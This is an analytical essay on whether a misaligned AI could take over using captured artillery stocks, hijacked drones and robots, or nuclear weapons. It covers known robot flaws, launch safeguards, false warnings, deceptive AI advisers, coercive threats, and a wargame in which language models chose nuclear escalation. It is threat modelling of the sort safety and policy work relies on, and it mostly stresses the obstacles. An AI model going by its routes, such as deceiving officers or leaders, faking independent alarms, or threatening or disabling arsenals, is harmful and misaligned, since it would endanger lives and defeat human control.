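Suppose an AI captured a million shells and had enough crews to fire them. If it used them at Ukraine's rate of 110,000 a month and got no more, they would last about nine months. If it also had the output of America's factories at the start of the war, 14,000 shells a month, it could keep firing for a little over ten months.

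| Shells fired per month | New shells per month | How long a million shells last |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0 | 9.1 months |
| 110,000 | 14,000 | 10.4 months |
| 110,000 | 40,000 | 14.3 months |
| 440,000 | 0 | 2.3 months |
| 440,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 months |

In these examples, the rate of fire matters far more than the factories. The captor could make its shells last by firing fewer, but then it would fall behind an enemy that fired more. Ukraine itself was rationing shells, and Reznikov asked the European Union for 250,000 a month because his guns could have used many more than they had.

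The captor might also lose part of the stock before using it. An army that knows where its own ammunition depots are can bomb them, and if it destroyed half the shells on the first night, the rest would last four and a half months instead of nine.

A gun also needs more than shells. A barrel wears out after very roughly 2,000 shots, so firing a million shells would take about 500 barrels. Each shell weighs around 45 kilograms, and at Ukraine's rate people would have to move some 165 tonnes of them every day, often by hand. Each of these supplies has its own S, c and r, and the gun stops when the first one runs out. Maintenance ran out first for the Afghan air force, and pilots may well run out first for the Taliban's.

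In a contest that lasts only weeks, the main limit is therefore the number of trained people who will use the weapons on the first day, rather than supplies. A large captured stock could supply heavy fighting for months, while Islamic State took Mosul and Tikrit within about two days of each other. An AI would probably have very few trained people, unless it had persuaded or deceived whole units beforehand. It might do better by disabling its opponents' weapons, which requires no crews, but somebody would still have to occupy the ground before the owners repaired their weapons.

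Captured weapons also contributed less to these two victories than they seem to have. Mosul's defenders and the Afghan army gave up before most of their equipment had changed hands, so the victors gained their arsenals largely as a result of winning. Islamic State then used the weapons it had captured to attack other cities. An AI could likewise use a first success to prepare for the next one, though the first would also warn its opponents.

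In a contest that lasts years, the outcome depends on how strong the enemy is. The Taliban still rule with captured rifles and trucks because no strong enemy is fighting them, which keeps c very low. Islamic State faced opponents who could build or buy new weapons and strike from the air, and it lost everything it had taken. The weapons a captor would most need against a modern army, such as combat aircraft, are also the first to fail without specialists and parts. Against a major power with its industry intact, an AI with a captured arsenal would probably have to win within months, or capture the factories too and keep them working.

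## Drones and robots that can be commanded remotely

Drones and robots have no crew on board, so a single intruder could in principle direct many of them. An AI that did this would have much less need to find soldiers to drive and load captured weapons. Factories now make millions of these machines a year, but most are unarmed, bolted to a factory floor, or unusable until a soldier has prepared them.

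### How many machines there are

Estimates of Ukraine's drone production differ by a factor of two. President Zelensky claimed in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A NATO deputy commander gave a figure of 5 million for 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*). Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026) expected 5 or 6 million, up from about 4 million in 2025. Ukrainian officials have some incentive to give high numbers because they are asking allies to fund more production. But production has clearly grown fast, as deliveries through the defence ministry's procurement agency rose almost 3.7 times in a year (Kyiv Independent, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps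 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an on-board camera, usually into the target. Russia also makes FPV drones, but there are better figures for its Gerans, long-range attack drones based on an Iranian design. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in August that Russia was making about 5,800 Gerans a month and had about 6,200 in stock, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026). By October, the agency put Russia's drone order for the year above 100,000 (Katola, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026). Forecasts that include small drones are far higher and much less certain. One is that Russia will use 20 million in 2027, which the Ukrainian aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko calls "absolutely unrealistic" in Fakti.bg's *Expert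 forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*.

An intruder can only capture drones that already exist, so the stock matters more than annual production. Russia's stock of Geran drones was about one month's output. If Ukraine also kept a month's output, it would have between 400,000 and 800,000 drones on hand. The actual stock may be smaller because units at the front use FPV drones quickly.

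The United States has far fewer drones. Its Drone Dominance programme ordered about 30,000 small attack drones after one competition in early 2026 and plans to buy about 60,000 after a second (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). It plans to buy roughly 300,000 in total, for $1.1 billion (Brest, 2026, *The US Military’s $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*). By mid-September the Army had 10,000 in its units and was distributing another 30,000.

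China makes around 2 million drones a year, according to TechRadar, mostly simple civilian models. The size of its military drone stock is not public. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) recommends using data from civilian manufacturers and research institutes to judge where the military technology is going, but this data cannot show how many drones the army has.

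Industrial robots outnumber any of these military stocks. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 4.7 million at work in 2024, more than 40% of them in China. Humanoid robots are still rare. Market researchers estimate that companies shipped about 13,000 to 16,000 in 2025.

Published counts of drones and robots give totals but seldom include the share that are networked, armed or able to act on their own, so the table gives rough judgements instead of percentages.

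| Machines | Networked? | Armed? | Able to act with nobody nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | Usually only in flight, by radio or cable to a pilot | Usually only just before use | Very few, since somebody must prepare and launch each one |
| Long-range attack drones | Some, in flight | Yes, once a crew has prepared them | Yes after launch, for a few hours |
| Civilian drones | Many, through a phone or the maker's servers | Almost none | A small share, in automatic docks |
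| Industrial robots | Many, mostly within one factory | No | Yes, at a fixed task, until something jams or runs out |
| Humanoid robots | Most | Almost none | Few, and not for long |

The machines that are easiest to reach are therefore mostly unarmed, while the armed ones are mostly switched off until somebody needs them.

### Two flaws shared by many machines

In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company whose humanoid and four-legged robots are popular because they are cheap. The flaw could let an attacker hijack a robot wirelessly, and that robot could then infect others nearby, according to Recorded Future's *The Future of Humanoid Robotics*. Laboratories, universities and police forces were already using the robots. Unitree acknowledged the flaw and said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to owners. It is unclear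 how many robots received them, and no outbreak among robots in ordinary use is publicly known.

The flaw was in a short-range connection, so an infection might spread quickly through a laboratory or warehouse but would reach another city only if somebody took an infected robot there. Robots that infect one another sound more dangerous than this because people compare them to computer viruses, which can cross the world in minutes.

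In the second case, The Verge reported in February 2026 that a man trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a video-game controller had found that he could access roughly 7,000 of the company's vacuums in about two dozen countries. He could move other people's vacuums and see through their cameras. DJI, which is also the largest maker of civilian drones, said it had fixed the problem with automatic updates that month.

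DJI's vacuums depended on the company's own servers, so one security flaw gave access to thousands of homes. This dependence also let DJI fix the flaw for everyone within days, without any action from owners. An AI that found such a flaw might therefore lose its access quickly, unless it controlled the manufacturer and could withhold the fix.

Neither case gave anyone a weapon. A vacuum can film a room or trip somebody up, but it can't open a door. A humanoid could do more harm, although the best-known example of one attacking people probably wasn't an attack. Recorded Future writes that a humanoid "turned on its human handlers" in May 2025. But Joe Rooke, who also works there, says in Fierce Network's *Hacked humanoid robots are an emerging security threat* that the robot was probably reacting to an error as though it were falling.

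### RAND's warning about robots

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) wrote *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* for RAND, which also ran the Robot Insurgency exercise. They consider what could happen when many more robots are in use and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, is available to control them. They warn that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving an attacker.

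The scenarios grow with the attacker's resources. One criminal might threaten a stranger with the stranger's own household robot, while an organised group might do this to many people as a campaign of terror. A hostile state or a misaligned AGI might attack a whole region. In the largest example, hijacked drones and ground robots carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while self-driving vehicles block the roads. The attack directly endangers about a million people and disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

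They have several reasons for concern:

- Robots already far outnumber the federal employees and soldiers who would have to protect the public from them.
- An AGI might be able to hack many robots and also coordinate them, which would be difficult for a human gang.
- A general-purpose robot can do more kinds of damage than a specialised one, for the same reason that it is more useful.
- Chinese companies lead the market for humanoids, so the United States could come to depend on machines that a rival government can influence.

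The port scenario is an illustration, and Vermeer and colleagues don't estimate its probability. It doesn't explain where the explosives come from or who loads them. A human accomplice could do this, or perhaps a future robot with skilful hands, but today's robots could not do it alone. To carry out more than a single strike, an AI would have to keep directing robots while owners everywhere removed their batteries.

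Vermeer and colleagues want manufacturers to design robots safely and secure them against intruders, with laws and liability to make sure that they do. Their suggestions include:

- using narrow, specialised software to control robots, and forbidding an AGI to replace that software without a person's approval;
- blocking wireless signals except from authorised sources, and updating a robot only while it is parked and plugged into an authorised charging station;
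- fitting robots with emergency shutdown receivers and with beacons that report where they are;
- leaving out any strength, sensors or computing power that a robot doesn't need for its job;
- banning armed, AGI-controlled general-purpose robots from civilian use.

The rule about charging stations would help against an attacker standing near a robot, as in the Unitree case. It would do much less against an attacker inside the manufacturer, because the authorised station would deliver the malicious update. Shutdown receivers have a similar weakness, because an AI that captured the shutdown signal could stop robots that people were using for defence. The people who control the signal would therefore need better security than the robots' owners have.

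Limiting a robot's abilities is more dependable because the limits still hold after an intrusion. A robot too weak to lift a person can't do so no matter who controls it. But buyers pay for strength and versatility, and Vermeer and colleagues accept that almost every broad restriction has an economic cost. Inspectors would also struggle to check so many machines.

### Steckler's objection and the limits on a captor

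Steckler argues that armies' current drones are poorly suited to a takeover. Even those sold as AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, and their AI is narrow, doing one job such as following a target. A person also has to switch on an FPV drone before it can fly, and a crew has to load a larger attack drone onto its catapult. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, likewise described current drones as largely remote controlled. He expected the shift to machine control to take decades.

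Human piloting is the weakest of these obstacles. An AI that took over the link between pilot and drone could fly the drone for as long as the link lasted, even if the drone had no intelligence of its own. But many of these links reach only a few kilometres, and some drones trail a fibre-optic control cable, which an AI could not take over by radio.

The need for a launch crew is a much stronger obstacle because it limits how many drones a captor could direct at once. The average number in the air is

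launches per day × hours per flight ÷ 24

If Ukraine launched 10 million small drones a year, or about 27,400 a day, and each flew once for 15 minutes, an average of about 285 would be in the air at any moment. Some drones fly many times and flights cluster at busy hours, but even ten times as many would be fewer than 3,000. An AI that seized all the drones in the air would control them for only minutes. It would then need soldiers to launch more, and they would stop as soon as the drones began hitting their own side.

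Long-range drones would give a captor more time. Russia launches 600 to 1,000 Geran drones in its largest raids, according to LB.ua, and the newer Geran-4 can carry a warhead of at least 50 kilograms for up to two and a half hours. A captor who redirected several hundred could do severe damage to a city. But Ukraine has kept fighting through many raids of this size, and Russia needs time to save up drones between them.

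Drones in storage are even less useful to an intruder. Romanenko points out that workers often assemble FPV drones at scattered sites, where they add the propellers and warheads. Batteries also need charging, and a drone in a warehouse is usually too far from anything worth attacking. In the first American competition, only 24% of the drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 designs tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. Range is improving quickly, but it is still much too short to cross a country.

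Jamming would affect an AI that had seized drones as it affects any other operator. The colonel in charge of the US Army's small attack drones told reporters that soldiers particularly needed practice with jamming, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* (2026). The Pentagon also sent more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East in 2026, compared with about 1,300 long-range attack drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

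More autonomy helps a drone keep working despite jamming. The Geran-4, for example, can recognise and follow a ground target by itself near the end of its flight. But a drone that no longer needs instructions may also be impossible to redirect, so anyone trying to take it over would have to change its orders earlier, perhaps before launch.

The variety of designs is a further protection, because a flaw in one maker's software may not exist in another's. Nineteen companies entered 23 designs in the second American competition. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, many of them uncrewed, in the first eight months of 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). But as with the varied equipment of power companies, this would probably delay a capable AI with many copies rather than stop it.

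### What docks, updates and shared suppliers would change

An automatic dock is a box in which a drone lands, recharges and waits for its next flight. Police forces and industrial companies already use docks for patrols and inspections. The need for people at launch and between flights is the main limit on the number of usable drones, and docks remove that need. But ordinary docks don't attach warheads, so an armed version would need either a machine to reload it or a stock of drones that soldiers had armed in advance.

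Ukraine has shown that armed drones can be launched remotely from unattended lorries. In June 2025, its security service opened the roofs of lorries parked near Russian air bases and sent out 117 armed drones. But people had spent about 18 months preparing the operation, and each drone could attack only once. An army that kept thousands of armed drones in similar launchers would already have done most of this preparation for an intruder.

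Robots might eventually also do the reloading. In May 2026, the American company Foundation released a video of its humanoid robot loading a mortar, though *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes the robot as moving "gingerly". A company's own video is weak evidence that a robot could do this for hours in mud without people to help it up after a fall.

An intruder in the manufacturer's systems could use remote updates to reach, from anywhere, every drone or robot that accepts the company's software, including those in storage once somebody connects them. But remote updates also get repairs to owners faster, as they did for DJI's customers. Armies can reduce the danger by testing each update on a few drones before installing it on the rest, though this delays the update for most of them.

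Drones from the same supplier can share the same flaws. Sixteen companies have won American contracts for small drones so far, but the official running the programme told Brest that he wanted the armed forces to settle on two to four. He wanted more than one to avoid supply problems, but this would also stop a flaw at one company from affecting every drone. The Pentagon is also moving towards common software for its uncrewed equipment, according to ExecutiveGov. If the companies all installed the same control software, a flaw in it could affect every drone, however many suppliers there were.

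The programme barred Chinese motors and battery packs from its second round of orders. The ban makes it harder for China to cut off supplies in a war but does little against hacking, since a bare motor contains no software to infect.

None of these changes gives a small drone more range or protects its radio link from jamming. With all three in place, an intruder could remotely launch a fleet that previously couldn't be launched that way, but the drones would still have to be near their targets and get past the defences there. The intruder would have the best chance against the bases and cities where the owners had put the launchers.

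### Evidence that the uncrewed share is becoming decisive

Purchases alone would be poor evidence. The number of drones that an intruder could use at once is roughly

N × s × r

where N is the number of drones, s is the share that depends on software the intruder controls, and r is the share of those that are charged, armed and able to launch without people. Suppose the United States bought 300,000 drones from three equal suppliers and an AI took over one supplier's software. If 1% of that supplier's drones were ready in automatic launchers, the AI would have 1,000. If half were ready, it would have 50,000. These shares are invented, but r is probably close to zero for small attack drones now, so an army could greatly increase the danger without buying a single extra drone.

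The clearest warning sign would therefore be armies keeping large numbers of armed drones in launchers that work unattended. The Pentagon's plan to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 is weaker evidence, because it shows that the Pentagon takes uncrewed weapons seriously but not that it will stop using crews to launch them.

The war in Ukraine already shows how much drones can do when people operate and supply them. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, told UA.News that Russian assault groups once numbered dozens of men and now often consist of only a few, because drones find and attack larger groups. But Russia still sends infantry to take ground. Stronger evidence that machines could replace soldiers on the ground would be uncrewed units capturing a position and holding it for weeks, with other machines bringing their ammunition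 and replacing their batteries.

If a government paid for drones by disbanding tank and artillery units, it would have less force left to fight a captured fleet. It could test this in an exercise in which its own drones were switched to the opposing side without warning and its crewed units had to defeat them. If the crewed units lost repeatedly, even though nobody helped the drones launch or rearm, that would be much better evidence of a decisive shift than the number of drones in warehouses.

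## Nuclear weapons: holding them and being able to launch them

An intercontinental missile can destroy a city on another continent, whereas a small drone has to start within a few kilometres of its target. An AI that could launch nuclear weapons might therefore have decisive force without an army or a factory. But launching them is much harder than holding them. Ukraine, for example, inherited one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals in 1991 but could not have used it.

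### Ukraine's inherited warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left Ukraine with 176 intercontinental missiles in silos, which could carry 1,240 warheads, and 44 strategic bombers with nuclear cruise missiles. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) puts the total at about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Other totals differ, partly because the number of cruise missiles is uncertain. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) reports counts of them ranging from 588 to more than 1,000. Another 2,500 or so shorter-range tactical warheads went back to Russia in the first half of 1992.

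Authority to launch the strategic weapons stayed in Moscow. "No one denied" this, according to an official US history quoted by the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Under agreements from December 1991, the Russian president was supposed to get the consent of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before using the weapons. This gave Ukraine a veto on paper, but it had no way to order a launch itself.

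Ukraine at first announced that it would seek operational control of the strategic weapons, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The former Soviet republics soon disagreed about what "operational" and "administrative" control of the rocket armies meant, according to a passage quoted in *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine*. The distinction matters because a government that pays and promotes missile officers may eventually win their obedience, even if another government keeps the codes.

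Ukraine also had far more technical help than most captors would have. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built some of the missiles, and its partner design bureau was in the same city. Budjeryn calls the inheritance of Kazakhstan and especially Ukraine "a generous starter package" for a country that wanted nuclear weapons, though both countries lacked key parts of a full weapons programme. The missiles were meant for targets in the United States, but Ukraine mostly feared Russia, so it would have had to prepare them for different targets.

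By a commonly repeated estimate, Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain full control of the weapons. Nobody tried, so this is an informed guess. The Cato Institute adds that even with control, Ukraine lacked the infrastructure to maintain the warheads safely. It would then have met the condition of command but had trouble with operation and endurance.

An AI that seized a missile base would probably be in a worse position than Ukraine was. Ukraine could have worked on the missiles on its own territory, with its own engineers, while other governments tried to negotiate. The AI's opponents would be at the base on the first day and would have strong reason to attack before the work was finished.

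### What the arsenal was worth in bargaining

The weapons were still valuable to Ukraine. According to Pifer, it wanted four things settled before it gave them up:

- what guarantees or assurances it would get for its sovereignty and territory;
- how it would be paid for the uranium in the warheads, which could be turned into fuel for power stations;
- who would cover the cost of destroying the missiles, silos and bombers;
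- how, where and under what conditions this would happen.

Ukraine and Russia thought they had a deal in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately. The United States then joined the talks, and the three presidents signed an agreement in January 1994. Ukraine promised to send all the strategic warheads to Russia. In return it got security assurances, compensation for the uranium and American help with dismantling. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996, and by the end of the decade Ukraine was among the largest recipients of US aid.

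The assurances proved much less valuable than the aid. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the weapons couldn't have prevented the invasion because Ukraine couldn't use them. Ukraine couldn't use them in 1994, but it might have become able to with another 20 years of work. The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* argues that much worse things would have happened long before 2014 if Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons. Both arguments depend on how other countries would have reacted, which nobody can know.

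Ukraine could bargain with weapons it couldn't launch because other governments feared what might happen later. Washington wanted to prevent any new nuclear states, and Pifer thinks its fixation on the warheads may have made them seem more valuable to some Ukrainians. But Budjeryn concludes that Ukraine wasn't trying to keep a nuclear deterrent when it claimed to own the weapons. Other governments could therefore offer things Ukraine wanted more than a deterrent, such as money and normal relations with the West.

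An AI that wanted to take over would be much harder to disarm through a deal. It might offer to return some warheads if a government left its data centre alone, but it would lose its leverage as soon as it returned them, and nobody could make the government keep its promise. Ukraine had the same problem with Russia, even though it was a recognised state with treaties and allies to appeal to.

### How states prevent an unauthorised launch

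Nuclear states want their weapons to work whenever the right person gives the order, and never otherwise. Americans call this the "always/never" problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes the American solution as a set of more than 200 separate programmes for detecting attacks, advising the president and sending orders to the forces.

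Several kinds of safeguard protect nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. Permissive action links are code locks inside the weapons, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Under two-person rules, nobody may be alone with a weapon or carry out a launch alone. Crews check that an order is genuine by comparing it with codes they already hold. Orders travel over dedicated communications, so breaking into a defence ministry's email doesn't let an intruder send one.

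The details differ between countries:

- In the United States, only the president can order a launch, and no other official has to agree. The people who carry out the order work in pairs, and firing a land-based missile normally takes crews in two separate bunkers.
- In Russia, the president decides. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have briefcases linked to the command system, but outsiders don't know exactly what each briefcase can do.
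- In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, though it has been putting more of its force on alert.
- British submarines don't need a code from outside to fire. They have to be able to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government, so Britain relies on several members of the crew acting together.

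An intruder who got into one computer would therefore be far from a launch. The intruder would also need valid codes, a way to send them, and crews who believed the order. The British system shows that states sometimes trust people more than locks. An AI would have to deceive or persuade a group of officers trained to be suspicious. Past coups provide better evidence about when officers obey illegitimate orders.

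Old equipment also gives some accidental protection. Participants in the FAS roundtable behind the 2025 report noted that much of the American command system is too outdated to run modern AI. The United States is now replacing it, which gives designers a chance to keep AI out of the most sensitive parts but also means this protection won't last.

All these safeguards are meant to stop unauthorized orders, so they do little to stop someone with the authority to order a launch from doing so for a bad reason. If an AI convinced a president that an attack was under way and the president ordered a launch, the codes would be valid and the crews would be doing their duty in carrying it out.

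### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of hijacked robots, wrote it with an engineer and a mathematician. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would want to.

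They considered three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear war, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarises:

1. A government deliberately includes AI in its decisions about nuclear weapons.
2. An AI deceives the people who make those decisions. It might use propaganda that makes a strike seem necessary, or manipulate the technical data that they rely on.
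3. An AI gains unauthorised control of nuclear weapons through computer networks, at some future time when safeguards are weak.

The three found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Their main reason is the weapons' physical limits. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all of the world's farmland. Vermeer expects that some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

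The other two scenarios worried the researchers more. They could not rule out extinction by a combination of diseases, and they thought a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. In every scenario, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and a way to keep running without human help.

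The last requirement is a serious obstacle, because a large nuclear war, like a general blackout, would threaten the AI's own data centres. An AI that had already replaced human industry could survive such a war, but by then it might not need nuclear weapons.

The result also depends on assumptions about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere and how long it would stay there. But these disagreements matter more for the number of deaths than for whether anybody would survive, since billions of people could die while others lived.

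### Extinction is a higher bar than takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about dangers from AI, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom kill everybody. In May 1940, German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. An AI that had won control this way could exterminate people later, by any method and over any length of time.

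The reply also points out that Vermeer and colleagues took two of their three nuclear routes, deception and unauthorised control, seriously. They set these aside only because a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't cause extinction, which the Observatory finds "hardly comforting". One commenter thought the reply judged RAND by a different standard, since RAND had deliberately chosen to study extinction. That objection is fair, but a threshold lower than extinction is the relevant one for takeover.

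The bombing of Rotterdam makes surrender look easier to force than it usually is. The German army had already overrun much of the Netherlands and could occupy the rest as soon as the Dutch stopped fighting. Over the following year, German bombing killed about 40 times as many people in Britain, but Britain did not surrender, largely because no German army could land there. An AI that destroyed one city with a stolen missile would be closer to Germany's position against Britain, because it could frighten people but could not occupy territory.

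RAND's conclusion therefore doesn't rule out takeover with nuclear weapons, but the reply doesn't show that it would be easy. An AI that controlled a few weapons would also need a surviving government that could order a surrender, and robots or human followers who could enforce it.

### False warnings

An AI might get people to use their own nuclear weapons. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways AI in or around nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely. They consider this a much more plausible cause of global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths, than swarms of autonomous weapons. Such swarms can't yet compete with existing weapons of mass destruction because of production limits and costs.

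The best-known false warning of a nuclear attack happened without any AI. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system showed an American missile launch, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to report to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm because he didn't trust the new system, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

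Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. But his reasoning shows why independent evidence is so valuable. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a tense day is 1 in 10,000. A satellite system detects 99% of real attacks, but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001)

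or about 9%. If a separate radar system with the same accuracy also shows missiles, the chance rises to about 99%. A commander who sees one alarm should usually doubt it, while one who sees two independent alarms should usually believe them.

The second figure is right only if the two systems are independent. If one computer program combines the satellite and radar data, a single fault or intrusion in it could produce both alarms. The chance of a real attack would then be close to 9% again, but the commander would still think it was 99%. FAS reports that the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to combine early-warning data from several command centres. This is fairly safe while officers can still look at each source separately, as Petrov did with the radar.

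A false warning would be a poor way for an AI to take over the world, because it would start a war between states without letting the AI choose the targets, which might include its own data centres. The AI would benefit only if it could survive the war better than its opponents. The greater danger is probably an honest mistake or, as with blackouts, an AI that doesn't care about surviving. AI-generated reports have already misled conventional forces, which usually have more time to check them than a nuclear commander does.

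### Advice to leaders

An AI adviser could influence a nuclear decision without access to any part of the launch system. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with nuclear and AI experts. Many participants thought that by 2040 an AI could plausibly advise leaders on at least some questions of escalation. Some argued that a good adviser could make war less likely by preventing human errors. Many others worried that an enemy could hack such an adviser, tamper with its training data or feed it misleading information.

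A misaligned adviser could do this without an enemy's involvement, by leaving out the option of waiting or describing an uncertain report as a probable attack. Leaders would be easier to mislead if they already trusted the adviser. The 2025 FAS report refers to considerable research showing that people often assume machines are more reliable than humans. They may follow a machine's instructions even when they can see good reasons not to.

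A single AI adviser would usually have to compete with generals, diplomats and foreign leaders. Consulting these people takes time, and the delay can itself prevent a war. A participant in the second roundtable covered by the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) points out that slow human diplomacy can help calm a crisis. AI might give leaders more time by analysing data sooner, but participants in the first roundtable feared that it would instead encourage faster decisions.

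### The King's College London simulations

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of how language models behave when they play the leaders of nuclear states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns, and wrote about 780,000 words to explain their decisions.

On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The two did not have to match, so a model could attack while promising restraint. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to imitate accidents in war.

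At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, but full-scale nuclear attacks on cities were rare. No model ever surrendered or conceded everything to its opponent, though models sometimes reduced the violence. Nuclear threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with deadlines than in open-ended ones.

The 95% figure doesn't measure the chance that an AI would start a nuclear war. In Payne's scenarios, the models faced severe crises and had nuclear weapons as a normal option. They may have treated the exercise as the game it was, with no lives at stake. People playing war games also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders have since 1945. Twenty-one games are too few to reliably estimate how often rare events happen.

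A more important difference from real command is that each model was the only decision-maker, and the simulation carried out whatever it chose. A real president has advisers who can object, and a launch order requires codes and officers to carry it out. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether an AI could get a launch order carried out. It does give some reason to doubt that today's models share people's strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons, which matters for anyone who wants to use the models as advisers.

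The models were also doing what Payne asked, so their aggression isn't evidence that they were misaligned or wanted power. An obedient model could give a leader equally dangerous advice.

### Threats and disabled arsenals

An AI that could launch a few weapons might prefer to threaten. A government that receives such a threat has to compare the cost of giving in with the damage it would avoid. It should give in if

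(a − b) × D > C

where a is the chance of an attack if it refuses, b is the chance of an attack if it gives in, D is the damage from an attack and C is the cost of the concession. Suppose D is 100 and C is 5. If refusing carries a 10% chance of attack and giving in reduces it to 1%, the government should give in, because 9 is greater than 5. If giving in only reduces the chance to 8%, it should refuse.

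To coerce a government with stolen nuclear weapons, a misaligned AI would have to convince it both that the AI could launch them and that it would not attack if the government complied. Having just stolen the weapons, the AI would find it hard to make that promise believable. It could prove its ability to launch only by launching something or revealing how it had gained control, and either would help its opponents find and close the security gap it had used.

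Threats work better for small demands than for large ones. A government might leave one data centre alone to save a city, but it would lose far more by handing over power permanently. The AI could make a series of small demands, each less harmful to accept than to fight. But governments know this tactic from dealing with one another, and often refuse an early demand to discourage later ones.

Disabling nuclear weapons might be more useful to an AI than launching them. At the 2025 roundtable, a participant suggested that an AI agent could take over the command system and prevent a launch. If governments hoped to deter a misaligned AI by threatening its data centres, this could remove their strongest threat. Preventing a launch would also be easier than carrying one out, since it requires no valid codes or cooperative crew.

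Disabling a whole arsenal would still be very difficult. Submarines at sea, missiles in silos and bombers use different equipment and communications, partly so that one attack can't stop them all. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an AI would have to disable each country's arsenal separately. Disabling only part of an arsenal would also be dangerous for everyone. FAS warns in its 2026 report that a country that expects to lose its weapons may feel compelled to use them first. The warning is about an enemy that uses AI to find hidden missiles, but a spreading fault in the command system could cause the same fear.

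### Policy on human control

The United States, Britain, France and China have all stated that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did so in November 2024, in a joint commitment by President Xi and President Biden. Russia, the only other nuclear power recognised by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has not made the same public promise about AI, though its doctrine says that the president decides on nuclear use.

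Russia has also been unusually willing to automate parts of its deterrent. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership, though by most accounts people in a bunker still had to take the last step. Geist and Lohn describe a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that would have to steer itself across the ocean because communicating under water is difficult. A person would launch it, and from then on an intruder would find it as hard to redirect as a self-guiding drone.

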